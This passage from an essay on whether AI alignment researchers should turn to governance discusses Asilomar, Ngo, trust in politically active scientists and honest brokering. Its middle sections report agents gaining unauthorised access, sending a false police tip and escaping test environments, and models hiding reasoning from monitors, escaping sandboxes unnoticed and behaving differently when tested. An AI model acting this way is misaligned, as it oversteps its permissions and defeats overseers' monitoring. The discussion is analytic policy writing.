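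Other writers are more tolerant of trespassing. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, though they must also judge well whose opinions to take seriously. Noahpinion, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, asks who decided which fields belong to which experts, and complains that Ballantyne does not consider whether trespassing might do some good. The complaint seems fair for AI governance, which is too new for anyone to have a long record in it.

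Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, quotes a guideline from the philosopher Mikkel Gerken that experts should qualify what they say outside their field when listeners could take it for expert testimony. It is more useful for witnesses to do this claim by claim than to issue a general disclaimer, as the atomic scientists did in 1945.

### Asilomar and the questions it left out

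Experts who know their field well can still settle a political question without saying so, by choosing what to discuss. The standard case is the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues around the world to stop some of these experiments because they feared altered bacteria might spread disease. The following February about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, in California, to work out how to resume them.

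They agreed on precautions that increased with the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few experiments would have to wait. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of biomedical research, issued similar rules for the researchers it funded. It began relaxing them in 1978, as the work came to look safer than people had feared.

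This self-regulation succeeded. Scientists paused their own most promising research before it had hurt anyone, and they debated the rules in front of journalists. Berg later wrote that hundreds of millions of experiments had followed without any documented hazard to public health. In 1975, only biologists could say much about whether a laboratory bacterium would survive in the human gut.

Critics object to what the organisers left out. One organiser, David Baltimore, told the opening session that the meeting would not deal with biological weapons or the ethics of altering human genes, and it kept to laboratory safety. How to do the experiments safely was largely a technical question, but making it the only question assumed that the research should go ahead and that decisions about its uses could wait. Those were value judgments, but the final recommendations showed only a table of risks and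 precautions.

Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, who study how societies govern science, made this criticism with the bioengineer Krishanu Saha in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), an essay on gene editing. They objected to treating Asilomar as a model for new technologies. In their view, the scientists at Asilomar defined the risk as one that scientists could manage, and so decided for everyone else what was worth worrying about. The neglected questions came back in the 1990s, when countries fought over whether to allow genetically modified crops in their fields at all, and rules for sealing a laboratory were little help. Hurlbut has also attacked the common belief that law always lags behind science, because it implies that scientists must first tell everyone else what needs governing.

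Asilomar's defenders can reasonably answer that nobody could yet engineer a crop or a human embryo, and that a meeting of a few days that took on every possible use might have agreed on nothing. People outside the profession could also check the scientists' rules and add to them. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to hold off on the riskier experiments and appointed a board of local residents to review them. The residents questioned scientists on both sides for months, then let the work go ahead with extra safeguards. This outside review supports Asilomar better than its safety record does.

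About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. The programme covered much of what the original organisers had excluded, including biological weapons and engineered organisms meant to live outside the laboratory, and historians and ethicists attended alongside biologists. Instead of agreeing on one set of rules, participants published "entreaties", appeals to particular audiences that individuals could choose to sign. These changes addressed the complaint about the narrow agenda better than the complaint about who sets it, because the organisers still chose whom to invite.

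Alignment research resembles the first Asilomar meeting, which asked how to contain a bacterium but not who might make a weapon of it. Asking only whether a model does what its operator wants similarly leaves out who the operator is. If researchers tell a parliament that a police system has passed every safety test, and the tests measured only whether the system obeyed its operator, legislators may conclude that it is safe for the public. Researchers can cause this misunderstanding without leaving their own field. To avoid it, they have to say which dangers the tests covered and which they left out, so they need to know something about the dangers left out.

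### Ngo's warning about power

One of the best-known warnings about experts' power came from inside AI safety. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. His examples include raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, trying to shape the values of AI systems, keeping research and models unreleased, and favouring job applicants who already worry about AI. He accepts that getting anything done takes some power. But he thinks this community seeks more of it than most advocacy groups do, because its members care intensely about results, feel that time is short and focus on elites.

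Other people then resist. An outsider cannot easily check anyone's motives, and people who want power for selfish reasons also offer good arguments for having it. Ngo argues that it is therefore sensible to judge a proposal partly by who would gain power from it. He sees this reaction in public criticism of billionaire donors and in the movement for open-source AI. As AI becomes more important, he expects the fights over it to attract people who are much better at winning them than AI researchers.

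Ngo's first remedy is legitimacy. He recommends work that informs the public or creates mechanisms to stop power from becoming too concentrated, because outsiders are less likely to see it as a power grab. He also recommends prioritizing broad competence. He thinks officials' ability to respond sensibly in confusing, stressful situations matters more than whether they already worry about AI risk, since events will eventually worry most of them. In a later addition, he warned against believing that it is one's job to "ensure" that things go well, because people who believe this will try to control anyone unreasonable enough to spoil their plan.

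That warning applies equally to an engineer who goes into government because nobody else there seems clever enough and to a technical team that plans to solve alignment in private and then present the world with the result.

Ngo worked at OpenAI when he published the essay, and OpenAI stood to gain if the safety movement had less influence. Readers objected that his employer was seeking far more power than the people he criticised. Ngo added a disclosure and wrote that AI companies are also strongly power-seeking, but that everyone already expects this of them. His job doesn't refute his argument, but the objection does reveal a gap in it. Safety groups often use their influence to restrain companies, and if they gave it up, the companies would keep their power and face less opposition.

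The comparison with other advocacy groups is also weak, because Ngo offers no measurements and any campaign raises money and recruits students. His best evidence, which he mentions only in passing, is that AI safety advocates were involved in founding three of the leading AI companies. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a spring 2026 article in Transformer, quotes the researcher Daniel Filan as saying that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something was going wrong.

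A later reviewer of Ngo's essay thought it underestimated polarisation. In this reviewer's view, AI safety will divide Americans along party lines once it becomes a major political issue, however cooperatively researchers behave. But new laws need public attention, so the movement has to accept some polarisation to get them.

### Acting without public support

Transformer makes a related criticism, that the movement acted for years without involving the public. Researchers, executives and officials talked in private, partly because they feared that publicity would start a race to build dangerous systems. The fear had some basis, since a bestselling book about the dangers of superintelligent AI helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. But when AI became a political issue, few voters knew or trusted the people who had studied it longest. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March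 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people. By then, a network of political committees with money from AI executives and investors had reported raising more than $75 million.

The article argues for a broad coalition that includes people worried about jobs, children and surveillance. The commentator Anton Leicht, whom it quotes, disagrees. He thinks the movement's strongest assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could destroy both. He also fears that a coalition covering every complaint about AI would drop human extinction from its agenda. A 2025 poll gives this fear some support, because extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group.

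Researchers who think the public has its priorities wrong are entitled to try to change them. Quietly persuading officials to act on the researchers' priorities instead is much harder to defend, even if the researchers are right, because voters never get the chance to object. Working through a coalition is slower and may produce worse policy by the researchers' standards, but unlike private meetings, it gives people outside the profession some power over the agenda.

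### What political advocacy does to trust

Psychologists and political scientists have tested the fourth harm, the loss of trust, in experiments. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, studied the effect on 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half, chosen at random, read a summary of the endorsement. The others read about *Nature*'s new visual design. Zhang then asked how much they trusted the journal and offered them articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus.

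Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63, both large effects. About 23 per cent of those who saw the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article on vaccines, compared with 37 per cent of those who didn't. Biden supporters' trust rose slightly or not at all. There was little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

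Trust in scientists in general fell much less, by between 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations among Trump supporters. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, reproduced Zhang's results and confirmed the loss of trust in *Nature*, but found weaker evidence that trust in the scientific community also fell. Zhang measured trust only once, right after people read the message, so the effect may have faded.

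Newer experiments suggest that the damage reaches beyond committed opponents. In *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, Pielke describes three experiments by Syropoulos and colleagues (2026), with a total of 6,281 participants, on journals' endorsements in the 2020 and 2024 elections. Participants who read an endorsement trusted science less than those who read a neutral description of the journal, and this was true of moderates as well as conservatives.

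Advocating a policy seems to damage a scientist's credibility much less than endorsing a candidate. In a 2014 experiment, published in 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed Americans a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. Depending on the participant, the post described new evidence, discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, called for action, or called for a particular measure. The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, by one of the team, reports that Wilson kept his credibility even when he argued for cutting emissions from coal-fired power stations, and lost some only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Conservatives found him less credible than other participants did, whether or not he advocated anything.

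Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that the researchers concluded from their sample of 1,235 people that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to advocate. But none of Wilson's posts was openly partisan, and participants rated all of them as more scientific than political. Zhang therefore treats the two experiments as compatible. Recommending a policy involves less political judgment than telling people how to vote, and scientists lose more credibility the more political judgment they exercise.

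Later studies fit this pattern loosely. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, gave almost 1,000 Dutch people a text about making gardens greener, which few people oppose. Readers found its author more credible when the text took a side. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, tested protest. In the first of their two experiments, 491 Americans judged a scientist who attended rallies slightly less competent and more hypocritical than one who gave public lectures, though no less persuasive. In the second, with 636 people, a scientist who broke the law in protest also lowered trust in the scientist's whole field. The team describes the damage to credibility as "small but reliable".

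### What the public wants from scientists

Surveys show a similar difference between advising and campaigning. In Research!America's *How important is it for scientists to inform elected officials*, 91 per cent of respondents in 2026 thought it at least somewhat important for scientists to tell politicians about their research and its effects on society. But Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024) reports a Pew survey in which only 51 per cent wanted scientists to take an active role in debates about scientific issues, while 48 per cent wanted them to establish the facts and stay out of policy. 67 per cent of Democrats favoured an active role, compared with 35 per cent of Republicans.

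Opinion elsewhere may be friendlier to experts in politics. University of Bath's *New global research reveals strong public trust in science* describes a survey of 71,922 people across 68 countries, in which a majority thought scientists should be more involved in policymaking. "Involved" could mean almost anything from answering questions to drafting laws, so we can infer little from this result about which kind of involvement people had in mind.

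### How far this applies to AI researchers

None of these experiments used an AI researcher, and the most important difference is probably the employer. Dave Wilson had no shares in a company that could profit from his advice. In a May 2026 survey of 4,262 British adults (Research Agenda's *Data*, 2026), 63 per cent rated their trust in scientists in general at seven or more out of ten. Only 34 per cent gave scientists in private companies that rating, a lower share than for scientists in government or climate research. Nearly half thought that scientists would not publish results their funders disliked.

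American figures point the same way. Kennedy and Kikuchi, in *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (2026), found that 77 per cent of adults were at least fairly confident that scientists would serve the public interest. For business leaders, the figure was 36 per cent, according to the full results in Pew Research Center's *Wave 182* (2026). A researcher at an AI company could be seen as a scientist or as a representative of business, and nobody knows which the public has in mind when one testifies. *There is not one public*, a 2026 paper on scientists' credibility, cites earlier work showing that people are more willing to let scientists influence policy when they believe the scientists' motives are public-spirited. Industry researchers therefore start with less trust, and have more reason to disclose what they own and who pays them.

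The distinction between parties and policies probably applies to AI too, because it depends more on how voters react to political opponents than on the science. So a researcher who explains to a committee why a safeguard fails runs little risk. An AI company that finances a political group, as Anthropic did in February 2026, is closer to *Nature*'s position, because its name is on both the donation and its researchers' findings. The results for climate science may overstate the danger for now if opinions about AI are less tied to party, but they would become more relevant as AI becomes a bigger election issue.

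### The reply that silence helps the lobbyists

Critics of the narrow focus answer that researchers who keep quiet still affect politics, because legislators will then hear mainly from companies with billions of dollars at stake. Massey University makes the same complaint about climate policy, where it says interest groups have filled the space that scientists left, not always with evidence. *What is the role of scientists in meeting the environmental challenges* argues that scientists might risk their credibility just as much by failing to advocate, especially when they judge a threat to be extreme. Dutch engineers who knew before the flood of 1953 that the dykes were too low would have struggled to justify keeping quiet to protect their reputation for neutrality.

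This shows that staying silent is not neutral. It doesn't show that every kind of speech does more good than silence, because that depends on what the speech achieves. *Nature*'s endorsement changed few minds. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, described protests against oil and gas drilling to 2,856 Americans. They had predicted that a scientist's support for a protest or participation in it would turn respondents against drilling, but it did not. A researcher who joins a march may therefore do nothing to weaken the lobbyists, and testimony cannot match the influence of $75 million in campaign spending.

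Researchers can help legislators check a company's claims better than lobbyists can. If a company says that nobody can strip the safeguards from its police system, an independent engineer who has done it in an afternoon can tell legislators so. The reply about lobbyists is therefore most convincing as a case for informing legislators, which also seems to lose researchers the least trust. It is weaker as a case for advocacy, though Kotcher's evidence suggests that openly campaigning for a particular policy still loses them fairly little trust.

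### Pielke's honest broker

Roger Pielke, who studies science policy, has proposed a way for experts to take part in policy decisions without making them. His 2007 book *The Honest Broker* describes four roles. A pure scientist publishes findings and pays no attention to their use. A science arbiter answers factual questions from decision-makers. An issue advocate tries to narrow the decision to one preferred option. An honest broker expands, or at least clarifies, the options and leaves the choice to others.

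For the law on police use of AI, an advocate might demand a ban on searching phone records. A group of honest brokers would set out a ban, a warrant requirement, independent audits and unrestricted use, and explain what each could prevent, how easily the police could get round it and how uncertain the estimates were. That would reduce three of the dangers, because the brokers would need experts from several fields, the value choice would stay visible, and the parliament would keep the power to decide. It might also increase trust. In the British survey that Research Agenda reports, 31 per cent said they would be more trusting if scientists explained uncertainties, and 19 per cent said the same about scientists advising policymakers on research findings.

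Pielke considers advocacy a legitimate choice for individual scientists, though one with drawbacks. He is much stricter about institutions, because their authority rests on serving everyone. His article recounts a 2006 interview in which he asked Frank Press, who headed the US National Academy of Sciences in the 1980s, why the Academy had never studied the technical side of President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Press answered that roughly 60 per cent of its members had signed a petition against the plan, so politicians would have dismissed any report, however balanced the committee. This is one man's explanation two decades later, and the Academy could have tried anyway. But it suggests that when enough members advocate as individuals, they can undermine the credibility of an institution that never took a position.

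The weakness of honest brokering is that somebody has to draw up the list of options. The biologists at Asilomar could have offered a wide choice of laboratory precautions without addressing biological weapons. A list of police powers can omit the option of not buying the system. Pielke calls it "stealth issue advocacy" when experts push a preferred outcome while claiming only to report the science, and a biased list of options would be a good way to do this. The best protection is to let people outside the group add options before the experts assess them. The Cambridge residents' board shows that ordinary citizens can do that kind of work.

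Honest brokering also works badly in some situations. If a researcher has strong evidence that only one of four options would stop a minister from using the police system to stay in power, presenting all four as open choices would mislead the parliament. The researcher should give that evidence to the group, which can report that the other three would fail. If the researcher also wants to campaign for the remaining option, it would be better to do so outside the group and under their own name.

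## Whether technical work is needed whatever happens in governance

The defenders' last reply is that any acceptable way of governing AI will need reliable systems. This doesn't depend on who is best placed or entitled to do governance work.

The reply that technical work is needed whatever happens in governance treats three different claims as one. The first, necessity, is that good rules cannot make an unreliable system safe. The second, robustness, is that technical work does good even if governance fails. The third, priority, is that a particular researcher should do technical work now.

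Even if technical work is necessary, it doesn't follow that a particular researcher should do it instead of governance work. Critics of narrow research think good governance is just as necessary, and if both are needed, necessity can't settle which one a person should choose. That depends on the marginal value of another person in each field. In the example of ten researchers and one lawyer, both kinds of work were necessary by assumption, and four researchers still did more good by moving to governance.

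Robustness gives more support to prioritizing technical work, because work that is useful whatever governments do is a kind of insurance. But a riskier project can be worth more. A project with an even chance of being worth 10 units or nothing is worth 5 on average, more than a project that is certain to be worth 2. So a researcher who relies on robustness still has to estimate how likely governance work is to succeed and how much a success would be worth.

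### Rules and unreliable systems

A law forbidding AI agents to break into other people's computers protects nobody unless the agents' makers can get them to comply or somebody can catch them in time. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists incidents from 2026 in which agents from three leading companies did neither what the law required nor what their makers wanted. OpenAI's agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at OpenAI itself. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department. Google's Gemini broke out of a testing environment and hacked several companies. Hacking was already a crime, and although a stricter statute might have made the companies isolate their tests better, it would not have made the agents more reliable.

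The best current evidence that technical work is needed whatever happens in governance comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, states that "Alignment is not solved" and that developers cannot yet guarantee their systems will behave as intended. Companies therefore rely on monitors, which are typically AI models that read another model's actions and written reasoning and stop it before it does harm. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many of these techniques are new and that nobody understands their limits well.

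In May, AISI's report *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based partly on 25 expert interviews, had predicted that such oversight would weaken as models improved. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the December post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that this was happening, in some respects faster than they had expected.

One of their tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out its working, because a monitor cannot read unwritten reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model had got beyond six-minute problems. These figures come from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report. Recent models are also better at keeping a given subject out of their written reasoning when told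 to, though they struggle over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

In another test, the researchers had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a system can reach. A monitor watched the models' actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, escaped unnoticed in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complicated steps. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

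OpenAI's own researchers also conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models which predict text better also reason better without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains. They call their measures of both abilities imperfect.

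The claim that technical work is needed whatever happens in governance is therefore well supported, but only for societies that mean to use powerful AI. A government can also deal with an unreliable system by forbidding anyone to build or use it. The AISI evidence doesn't settle whether technical work should take priority over governance work. It strengthens the case for adding another good researcher on monitoring, but also for requiring companies to keep their models' reasoning readable, because a company that did so alone might fall behind its competitors.

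### Methods that only cautious companies adopt

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a 2026 forum essay, challenges the claim that technical work is needed whatever happens in governance. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The essay's argument has four premises: companies with more capable AI improve it faster; cautious companies develop AI more slowly than reckless ones; reckless companies are more likely to cause a disaster; and cautious companies will adopt more safety methods than reckless ones unless advocates get governments to enforce those methods.

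Suppose two companies each need ten months to build a new generation of models. The cautious one then spends two months testing each generation, while its reckless rival does no testing. In five years, the cautious company produces five generations and its rival produces six. If safety researchers persuade the cautious company to test for five months instead, it produces only four. The research has made the cautious company's models safer, but it has also increased the rival's lead from one generation to two.

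The essay concludes that strong research with weak policy is worse than weak research with weak policy, and that strength in both is best. It doesn't discuss strong policy with weak research, the combination that would test whether technical work is needed even when governance is strong. A regulator in that position could halt any company but would have no good way to tell which models were dangerous, so it would have to slow everyone down or guess.

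Some evidence suggests that companies adopt safeguards unevenly. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* noted that protection "still varies across companies" and that the AI Security Institute could get round the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time its testers needed to find a general way past a model's safety rules had risen about 40-fold between generations, from minutes to several hours, so some companies evidently invest in protection.

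The author admits that the premise about speed is probably the weakest. Investors or customers might prefer safer companies, a reckless company might lose time recovering from its own failures, and quicker tests would slow cautious companies less. How widely a safety method spreads depends heavily on whether it also improves the product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback spread through the industry partly because it made models more useful. A method that takes three extra months and mainly protects people who aren't customers will spread much less without a law requiring it. The claim that technical work helps whatever happens in governance is therefore most plausible for methods that customers will pay for. Many of those methods make a system better at following instructions, which also makes it more useful to an interior minister planning a coup.

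Even if the whole argument succeeds, it doesn't follow that researchers should stop doing research. The author wants more money for lobbying and policy work, ideally without cutting research budgets.

### Casper's case against alignment research

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who is joining Harvard as a professor of public policy, went further in a 2025 essay. He argued that alignment is enough for safety only if AI's wider effects on society cause no catastrophe and the people in control are reliably benevolent and responsible. He expects powerful AI to spread, as earlier technologies did, so some of its developers will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless. He compares AI to nuclear technology, which reliably produces electricity or destroys cities, depending on what its users want. The danger of nuclear war remains because of institutions, and engineers cannot remove it. Casper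 therefore sees AI safety as an endless struggle, and wants the field to concentrate on government capacity, transparency, accountability and preparing for disasters.

He restated the case in a June 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates. His main example was OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, released in April 2022 with filtered training data and strict controls. Casper has found no evidence that any online community regularly used it to make fake pornography of real people. Stable Diffusion, a comparable model that anyone could download, came out that August. Its makers had trained it on largely unfiltered images from the internet. Fake pornography spread anyway, and DALL-E 2's good safeguards made little difference to the overall problem.

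Casper told Shapira that he would probably press a button to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He thinks such research helps companies avoid accountability, because they can present alignment as the real safety problem and deflect questions about their business models and power. This can happen whatever the researchers' motives. But the natural remedy is to make companies answer those questions, for example through liability laws, which Casper also supports. Cancelling the research would remove one excuse but leave the companies as unaccountable as before.

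Casper's other argument relies on the Jevons paradox. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines could increase total coal use, because people used the engines more. Safer AI might similarly encourage companies to deploy it more. If a new method halves the chance of disaster in each deployment but companies deploy three times as many systems, the total risk rises by half. If they deploy only 50 per cent more, it falls by a quarter. Casper thinks a rise in total risk is plausible but offers no measurements, so his argument is a reason to study how companies respond to safety research.

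Casper also doubts that technical work is necessary. He thinks it more likely than not that researchers are already good enough at alignment. He points to failures in 2025 and early 2026, when ChatGPT flattered users excessively and Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's AI company, praised Hitler and undressed people in photographs. He says researchers understood how to prevent all of these by the end of 2023, but the companies didn't bother. For every catastrophe that surprises a responsible developer, he expects 10 or 100 caused by people who ignored good practice or meant harm.

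This was a reasonable reading of those failures, but it fits the incidents that O'Keefe and Winter describe less well. Casper could point out that known precautions might have contained some of those agents. But AISI's results suggest that one of the main precautions, reading a model's reasoning, is becoming less dependable even for developers who use it conscientiously.

Casper, the critic most hostile to alignment research, still spends about half his time on technical work, mostly on safeguards that survive when someone retrains a freely available model on harmful data. He distinguishes this from alignment because it makes systems less capable in dangerous areas instead of more obedient. He told Shapira that if the field could make these safeguards ten times as robust, he might move to governance completely. But his favourite example, Stable Diffusion, is a problem for this work too. Its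 makers didn't filter their training data, and developers like them would install better safeguards only if they chose to or were forced to.

### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, a technical alignment researcher, replied under Casper's essay that hardly anyone held the view Casper was attacking. He said that practically every alignment researcher he could think of talked about governance and competitive pressure to cut corners "all the time". He pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had switched from technical work to governance, and guessed that 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, was steering about as many people towards governance and outreach as towards technical alignment.

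Byrnes thinks avoiding extinction requires either never building superintelligent AI or both working out how to build it safely and ensuring that everyone does so. He compares alignment research to the development of BSL-4 laboratories, which have the strictest precautions for handling viruses. Some scientists study dangerous viruses in less secure laboratories, but that doesn't make BSL-4 a waste of time. Byrnes wants one group to make the precautions cheap and easy to use, another to campaign for their use, and a third to argue that scientists should not do the riskiest research at all.

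Casper answered that large parts of the field act as if alignment were sufficient, whatever they say. Byrnes called this circular, because people whose job is technical alignment will spend their time on it. Casper then said that he was addressing the leading companies and their allies, who he thought focused on alignment more than its usefulness justified. This complaint is narrower, and Byrnes's list of independent researchers and charities doesn't address it.

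Byrnes is convincing about what researchers believe, but believing that governance work is necessary doesn't get more of it done. He also objected that Casper wrote as if the two kinds of work were in competition. Society can do both, but each researcher has limited time to divide between them, so the BSL-4 comparison doesn't settle which group a newcomer should join. Another commenter partly got around this problem by doing technical safety work, because it was their comparative advantage, and giving nearly all their donations to governance.

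Shapira and Casper disagree because they expect AI to develop differently. Shapira thinks a superintelligent system that goes wrong would leave no second chance, so the technical work has to succeed the first time. Casper expects mistakes to be easier to recover from. If he is right, institutions that notice and correct failures are more valuable. A commenter on the 2025 essay argued that the institutional problem will last a few decades at most, because AI systems much smarter than people will transform the difficulties governments now have in cooperating. Someone who expects that has a strong reason to put technical work first, but the reason depends on the forecast and doesn't follow just from technical work being necessary.

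### Technical governance work

A researcher can also work between the two fields, in technical governance. *Techies Wanted*, a guide to such jobs, lists evaluations of what models can do, ways to track computing power, protection against the theft of models, and engineering that reduces a policy's drawbacks. For example, a ban on publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, would hinder outside scientists who study it. A platform that let them run experiments without downloading the weights would remove much of that obstacle and might make the ban easier to pass.

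Regulation often assumes that such tools already exist. In 2024, *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* called for research to close the gap between the technical methods regulators assume they have and those they do have.

*AI Governance Needs Technical Work* estimated early on that the equivalent of 8 to 15 full-time people did this work. At a later meeting in Washington, Heim counted 200 or 300 people in the room (*Day 2 Opening Remarks*), though not all of them will have worked on it full-time. According to 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance*, there are still far more jobs than qualified applicants, and many require only modest technical credentials. If so, an engineer who would be unremarkable in an alignment team might be hard to replace in a regulator's office, though on a much lower salary.

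### What an inspector needs to know

A rule that nearly every politician supports can still fail because of technical details. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of computer chips above a certain performance threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, within months Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip with the same underlying design and one specification changed just enough to escape the rule.

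A duty to test models raises a harder problem. Suppose a parliament bans the sale of any AI system to the police unless it refuses at least 999 out of 1,000 unlawful requests, such as an order to search phone records for strike organisers. Choosing that figure is a political decision, but checking whether a system meets it takes technical work. An inspector would learn little from 300 test requests, because a system that failed one time in 500, twice the permitted rate, would have a better than even chance of refusing them all. To be 95 per cent confident that a system met the standard, the inspector would need it to refuse about 3,000 requests without a failure.

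That calculation assumes that the system treats the inspector's requests as it would treat a police officer's. Somebody has to check this before anyone can enforce the rule. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, compares the problem to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust until they were over. Volkswagen's engineers had to design that software, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that models sometimes perform differently when they are being monitored. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, 3,000 perfect answers are weak evidence of what it will do at a police station.

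Inspectors could make their tests look more like real police work, examine the model's internal workings, or check samples of its behaviour after the sale, but all three need more research. The article cites a March 2026 report by America's National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring after release was much less developed than testing before it. The article also recommends giving every major testing framework an expiry date, because developers and their models adapt to any fixed test. Technical governance work is not a substitute for alignment research, because inspectors depend on the same science of why models behave as they do.

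### Can better tools drive regulation?

Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher who advises engineers against moving into politics, argues in *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance* (2026) that regulation often follows when engineers make a problem measurable or a solution cheap. He also argues that building such tools is now the most useful thing a technically skilled person can do. His examples come from climate policy, food safety and the COVID-19 pandemic.

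| Technology | What it made possible | What people still had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of methane leaks | Tracing a leak to one operator | Standards for fuel imported into the EU |
| Rollers that simulate a road | Repeatable tests of cars' fuel use | American fuel-economy standards |
| Cheap wind and solar power | Clean electricity that competes on price | Early subsidies |
| Genetic sequencing of bacteria | Tracing food poisoning to its source | Recalls and penalties |
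| Cheap pasteurisation | Safe milk as the ordinary choice | Compulsory standards |
| COVID-19 tests and vaccines | Seeing the virus spread and preventing illness | Public-health rules and vaccination programmes |

The examples show that legislators cannot enforce a standard nobody can measure, but they are weaker evidence that measuring something leads governments to set a standard. Steinhardt picked cases in which regulation followed and did not count the measurements that governments ignored. Even in one of his own examples, the continuous measurement of carbon dioxide in Hawaii since 1958, the resulting graph became the foundation of modern climate policy, yet global emissions kept rising for decades.

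Lower costs have done more without political help. Once solar power was cheap, companies bought it to save money, and one reader of the essay hopes that parts of AI safety will go the same way. This should work when the buyer wants what the safeguard provides. A hospital will pay for a cheap test that shows whether an AI system might delete patient records. But a minister who plans to stay in power won't buy a system that refuses unlawful searches, however cheap it becomes. Market demand helps least against misuse by the customer, and stopping that misuse takes a law or a supplier willing to refuse.

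Steinhardt accepts that political will matters but thinks voters and policymakers already want regulation and lack the means to carry it out. The chip rules support this. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close a loophole that let companies use restricted chips over the internet. But export controls on a rival are an unusually popular form of regulation, and governments may be much less eager to limit their own surveillance.

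Under a proposal discussed on a Lawfare podcast, legislators would pass a rule now with an "automatability trigger" that brought it into force once AI had made compliance cheap. That would address the complaint that regulation crushes small companies, and give engineers a definite target. But a company that disliked the rule would have a reason not to build the tool that triggered it, so the work might fall to public bodies or independent researchers. Even if they made compliance cheap, the rule would take effect only if a legislature had already passed it.

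## The charge that the argument is a convenient evasion

All four replies to the critics let alignment researchers continue technical work that they enjoy and that usually pays better than governance work. Critics therefore suspect that researchers use the replies as excuses.

### What the charge claims

The charge is about how someone uses the argument, and it depends on whether they would still accept the argument if it required them to do the governance work. Suppose a researcher declines to brief a parliamentary committee because a policy specialist would give up less valuable work to do it. The specialist then falls ill, and the researcher becomes the best person available. If the researcher then gives another reason to stay in the laboratory, comparative advantage was probably not the real reason for declining.

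Whether the argument is sound doesn't depend on the researcher's motives. A researcher who is making excuses may still be right that the specialist would have done better, and a colleague who sincerely believes that enough people work on governance may be wrong. Critics who treat a researcher's motives as a refutation commit what philosophers call the "genetic fallacy", which is rejecting a claim because of where it came from.

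Convenience is still a reason to check an argument more closely, because people look harder for mistakes in conclusions they dislike. Suppose, using invented figures, that a researcher accepts 90 per cent of the sound arguments they hear. They also accept 20 per cent of the unsound ones when they don't care about the conclusion, and 60 per cent when the conclusion suits them. If an argument has an even chance of being sound, the researcher's agreement raises that chance to about 82 per cent when they don't care about the conclusion, but only to 60 per cent when it suits them. Convenience doesn't make the argument itself any worse, and anyone who can check its premises doesn't need to rely on the researcher's agreement.

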